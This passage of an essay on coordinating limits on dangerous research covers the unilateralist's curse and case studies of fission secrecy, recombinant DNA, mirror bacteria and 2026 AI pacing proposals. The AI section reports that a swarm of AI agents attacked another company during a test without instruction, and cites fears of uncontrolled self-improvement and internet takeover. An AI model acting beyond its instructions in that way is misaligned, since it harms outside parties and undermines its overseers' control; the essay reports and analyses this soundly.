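With v at 6 billion, this exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one such event every 83 million years. If humanity instead starts to settle other stars in a thousand years, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and r can be as high as 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. The table shows the expected benefit as a multiple of the benefit from public health.

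| How often an event cancels the difference | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| Once in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| Once in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| Once in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The results are very sensitive to the assumptions. Reducing risk would be better even without space settlement if $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, life in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, and r were below about 0.006.

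Nobody knows r, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favours the long-run option. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. The expected benefit is then at least 47 million divided by a million, or 47 times the benefit from public health. But nearly all of that benefit depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, and on the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney considers the difficulty of prediction a serious but not fatal challenge, and he worries that the case for acting on the far future may depend on probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. People who refuse to bet on such small probabilities could reasonably choose public health.

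He assumes that the debate isn't about harmful side effects, so his models leave out a problem that matters a lot for coordinators. Suppose a research policy will change humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and its designers are 51% sure that the change is for the better. The expected gain is only two in a hundred million. If their actual chance of being right is 49%, the expected harm is just as large. A huge future multiplies the value of good policies and the harm of mistaken ones by the same factor.

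The difficulty of prediction is therefore a strong argument against a central plan that aims directly at the best future. It is a weaker argument against limiting a specific danger that people understand and couldn't reverse. Tarsney notes that the effects of changing institutions or values may fade sooner than the benefits of preventing extinction, because people can undo such changes or might have made them later anyway. The effects of most research delays would fade in the same way, and the exceptions would mainly be delays that give people time to prevent something permanent.

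### Misused power and outdated rules

Someone with the power to stop any dangerous research could also stop research that threatens only them. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the police arrested Lysenko's leading critic, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. Geneticists in other countries carried on, so Soviet biologists could eventually learn the subject from them. A world authority for science might have stopped those geneticists too, leaving no one to learn from.

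Advanced AI could make such an authority much stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main challenges. Its recommendations include spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. But these measures would also increase the number of groups able to do something dangerous on their own.

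Enforcing agreed limits takes less power than carrying out a central plan, but how much it takes depends on what the limits cover. Inspectors can check a few large factories without watching anyone else. To stop something that any biology student could do at home, a government might have to watch everyone, and it could then use that surveillance against its opponents. Companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep out competitors or raise prices.

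Rules can also last longer than the reasons for them. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so it banned quiet supersonic flights too, and manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter aircraft. President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban in 2025. Regulators could have avoided much of this by limiting noise or setting a date for review. But a scheduled review also gives a rule's opponents a chance to end it, even if the danger remains.

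### When the most optimistic group decides

Leaving each group to decide for itself exposes everyone to the unilateralist's curse, even when all the groups mean well. If ten groups could each release a harmful organism, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance of a release is 65%, because one group's mistake is enough.

A better decision rule can almost remove the problem. The next table assumes that each group also has a 10% chance of misjudging a beneficial release as harmful.

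| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 65% | Almost 100% |
| One group, chosen beforehand, decides for all | 10% | 90% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |

If all ten groups must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and 65% of beneficial releases never happen. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. So a badly designed agreement could be as harmful as no agreement.

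The majority rule does so well here because the groups' mistakes are independent. If the groups all relied on the same study, an error in it would mislead all of them, and every rule in the table would let a harmful release through 10% of the time. Groups therefore have a reason to form their own opinions before comparing them.

Groups that can't communicate can still reduce the risk by asking, before acting alone, what they would believe if they knew that everyone else had considered the same step and decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the values of actions and the errors in estimating them both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group should act whenever its estimate of an action's value is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also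 suggest that people should defer to laws, customs or a majority vote in how they act, even if they still disagree.

In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had about two dozen rabbits shipped from England to Australia so that he could hunt them. Many other people could have done this. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In 2022, Joel Alves and colleagues used genetic evidence to trace the invasion mainly to Austin's shipment. Others had brought rabbits to Australia before him without causing an invasion, which would have made each new attempt look safer.

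The obvious objection to deferring to the majority is that many people in history have done good by defying it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most officials with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that universal deference would have made the past better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, stresses this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember dissenters who succeeded better than those who failed. They add that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have corrected for that.

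The objection is strongest for ideas, since Kitcher's models showed that a community benefits when some members keep working on unpopular theories. If those members are wrong, they mostly waste their own time. The objection is weaker for releasing an organism, because everyone else has to live with the result. A rule that applied only to irreversible steps would not affect most dissenters.

### Fission physicists, 1939–40

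In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released at least two more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working in New York, wanted physicists outside Germany to keep such results private. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was looking for the extra neutrons. Joliot's team found them and published the discovery in March.

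Szilard then persuaded several American laboratories to hold back their results, although his colleague Enrico Fermi was reluctant. British physicists were willing to join. In April Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski refused, telegraphing that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported related work. The historian Spencer Weart, who reconstructed the episode in 1976, also described their belief in open science and their wish to be first. The Americans gave up and published.

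On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German War Office that nuclear physics might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. German physicists had known about fission for months, so they might have realised this without the French paper, but probably not as soon.

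A second attempt at secrecy worked better. After war broke out, Joliot's team put its ideas about chain reactions into a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on fission before journal editors decided whether to publish them. Fermi and Szilard also kept quiet about a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it useful for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, apparently because of impurities, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Some historians think that American secrecy slowed Germany down. Others point out that German officials knew about the impurities and thought pure graphite would cost too much.

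Secrecy also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

Physicists also could not rely on one another to stay silent for long. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and vowed to tell nobody. He told his colleagues when war began, because he feared that Germany was building one. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British project, but a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to persuade the government. Rotblat's choice depended on a guess about German progress, which he later decided he had overestimated.

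### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

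The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its risks. For the riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976, then began to relax them within three years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. So rules are sometimes relaxed once the reasons for them weaken, at least when the people who follow them keep testing whether the danger is real.

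The rules burdened some researchers more than others. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard travelled to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because the rules required a high-security laboratory for its work on the human insulin gene. Contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with the new company Genentech avoided most of these restrictions by using synthetic DNA, and got bacteria to produce human insulin that same year.

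Asilomar succeeded in that scientists agreed to pause their experiments, did so, and resumed under rules they mostly followed. It is poor evidence that coordination prevents disasters, since the danger seems to have been small. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret program to make them, partly with the new genetic methods.

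### Mirror bacteria since 2024

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, but some laboratories had begun working on steps towards it.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without provoking a normal defence. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them. Adamala and her co-authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it was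 safe. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

Several of the people who gave this warning stood to lose by it. Adamala, for example, had worked towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the danger at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells.

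Stopping this early gives up little because researchers can still pursue most of the benefits. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Deciding where to stop is difficult. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. Some chemists worry that a broad ban would block useful work to prevent something that may never happen.

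Mirror bacteria are an unusual case because scientists identified the danger before anyone had a product, a competitive lead or an army that depended on the technology. But restraint is easy while nobody can make a mirror bacterium, and it will be harder to maintain if the remaining steps become cheap.

### AI developers in 2026

AI developers considered limits much later, when they were already competing for enormous profits. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international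 coordination to pace automated research*.

In the letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The employees also said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. However, the US government could already restrict individual companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model.

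In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, which he feared could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months, but he gave no calculation to support this forecast.

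Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach agreements with rivals such as China. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, but that they could now make good use of an extra year or two.

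The Cuban Missile Crisis provides historical support for wanting more time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical version ten times as fast, lasting 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

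OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

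Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some reason to be suspicious. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so he is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind.

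On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could help outsiders find out what companies are doing, but these terms don't set how fast any company develops AI.

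Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also let regulators stop a company from training or using a model that was too dangerous. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60–90 days before using it to improve the next one.

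Anthropic also took some of these steps alone. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It also planned to test a 14-day version of the waiting period.

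Such waits could slow progress. Suppose a company would otherwise finish a new generation of models every 120 days, and each generation helps to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and cut the rate of progress by about 10%, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and cut the rate by about 43%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep making progress with older models while they waited.

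Some critics think these steps are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them, because Anthropic also has to develop powerful AI quickly to lead, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei admits this tension but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models that autumn, and links to news of a lawsuit seeking to stop several companies from developing AI at all.

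Other critics would say a slowdown could make things worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slow progress can prolong a dangerous period, which might apply here if advanced AI would soon help protect people from other risks. A company that slows down alone may also let a less careful one take the lead. Both objections are weaker if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer and most of the leading developers slow down together.

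Few of these commitments were binding by December 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US legislation as largely stalled, although the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

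### What the successful cases share

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Who coordinated | What they tried to limit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Physicists in a few countries, then American journals | Publication of results that could help build a bomb | Lost credit and slower sharing of results | Failed in 1939, partly worked in 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists, then funders | The riskiest experiments, until they agreed on precautions | A seven-month pause, then extra safety measures | Scientists complied, and no known disaster followed |
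| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Biologists, funders and international bodies | Creation of mirror bacteria | Little so far | Wide support, but no hard test yet |
| AI, 2026 | Companies and their employees, with some government involvement | The pace of the most advanced development | At least six weeks for one company, plus safety staff | New checks and some delays, but no common limit |

In the two biological cases, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them published it, so colleagues could notice if someone broke the agreement. Most laboratories could also get much of what they wanted by other means, such as using weakened bacteria or making mirror molecules chemically. The feared disaster would have affected everyone and given hardly anyone a military advantage. The ozone treaty was similar in that there were few producers, monitoring stations could detect the chemicals, and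 substitutes were affordable.

Coordination can fail even with few participants. Only a few laboratories were close to measuring the neutrons from fission in 1939, yet one refusal ended the agreement to withhold results. Once war began, physicists on each side had a strong reason to keep secrets from the enemy but an equally strong reason to continue the research, and governments had no substitute for a bomb.

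AI has some of the features that make coordination easier. Few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. But outsiders can't easily see improvements to the software, which is partly why Amodei wants evaluators inside companies. A company or country that slows down alone also gives up an advantage and gets nothing to replace it. On this comparison, outside inspection looks easier to achieve than a common limit on speed, and events in 2026 roughly fit that.

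These four cases can't support much more than a guess. People remember Asilomar because it went smoothly, and nobody hears about an agreement that kept a discovery completely secret. The mirror bacteria and AI cases aren't over. Successful cases can also easily share features by chance. If someone considered twelve possible features, each present in half of all cases whether or not they succeed, any two successes would share three of them on average.

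Cases outside the table only partly fit the pattern that agreements are harder to keep when many people can break them. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to edit the genes of babies before people had settled questions of safety and ethics. Many laboratories already had the tools, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, which fits the pattern. But a treaty banning biological weapons had only a few powerful members to worry about at first, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for nearly two decades.
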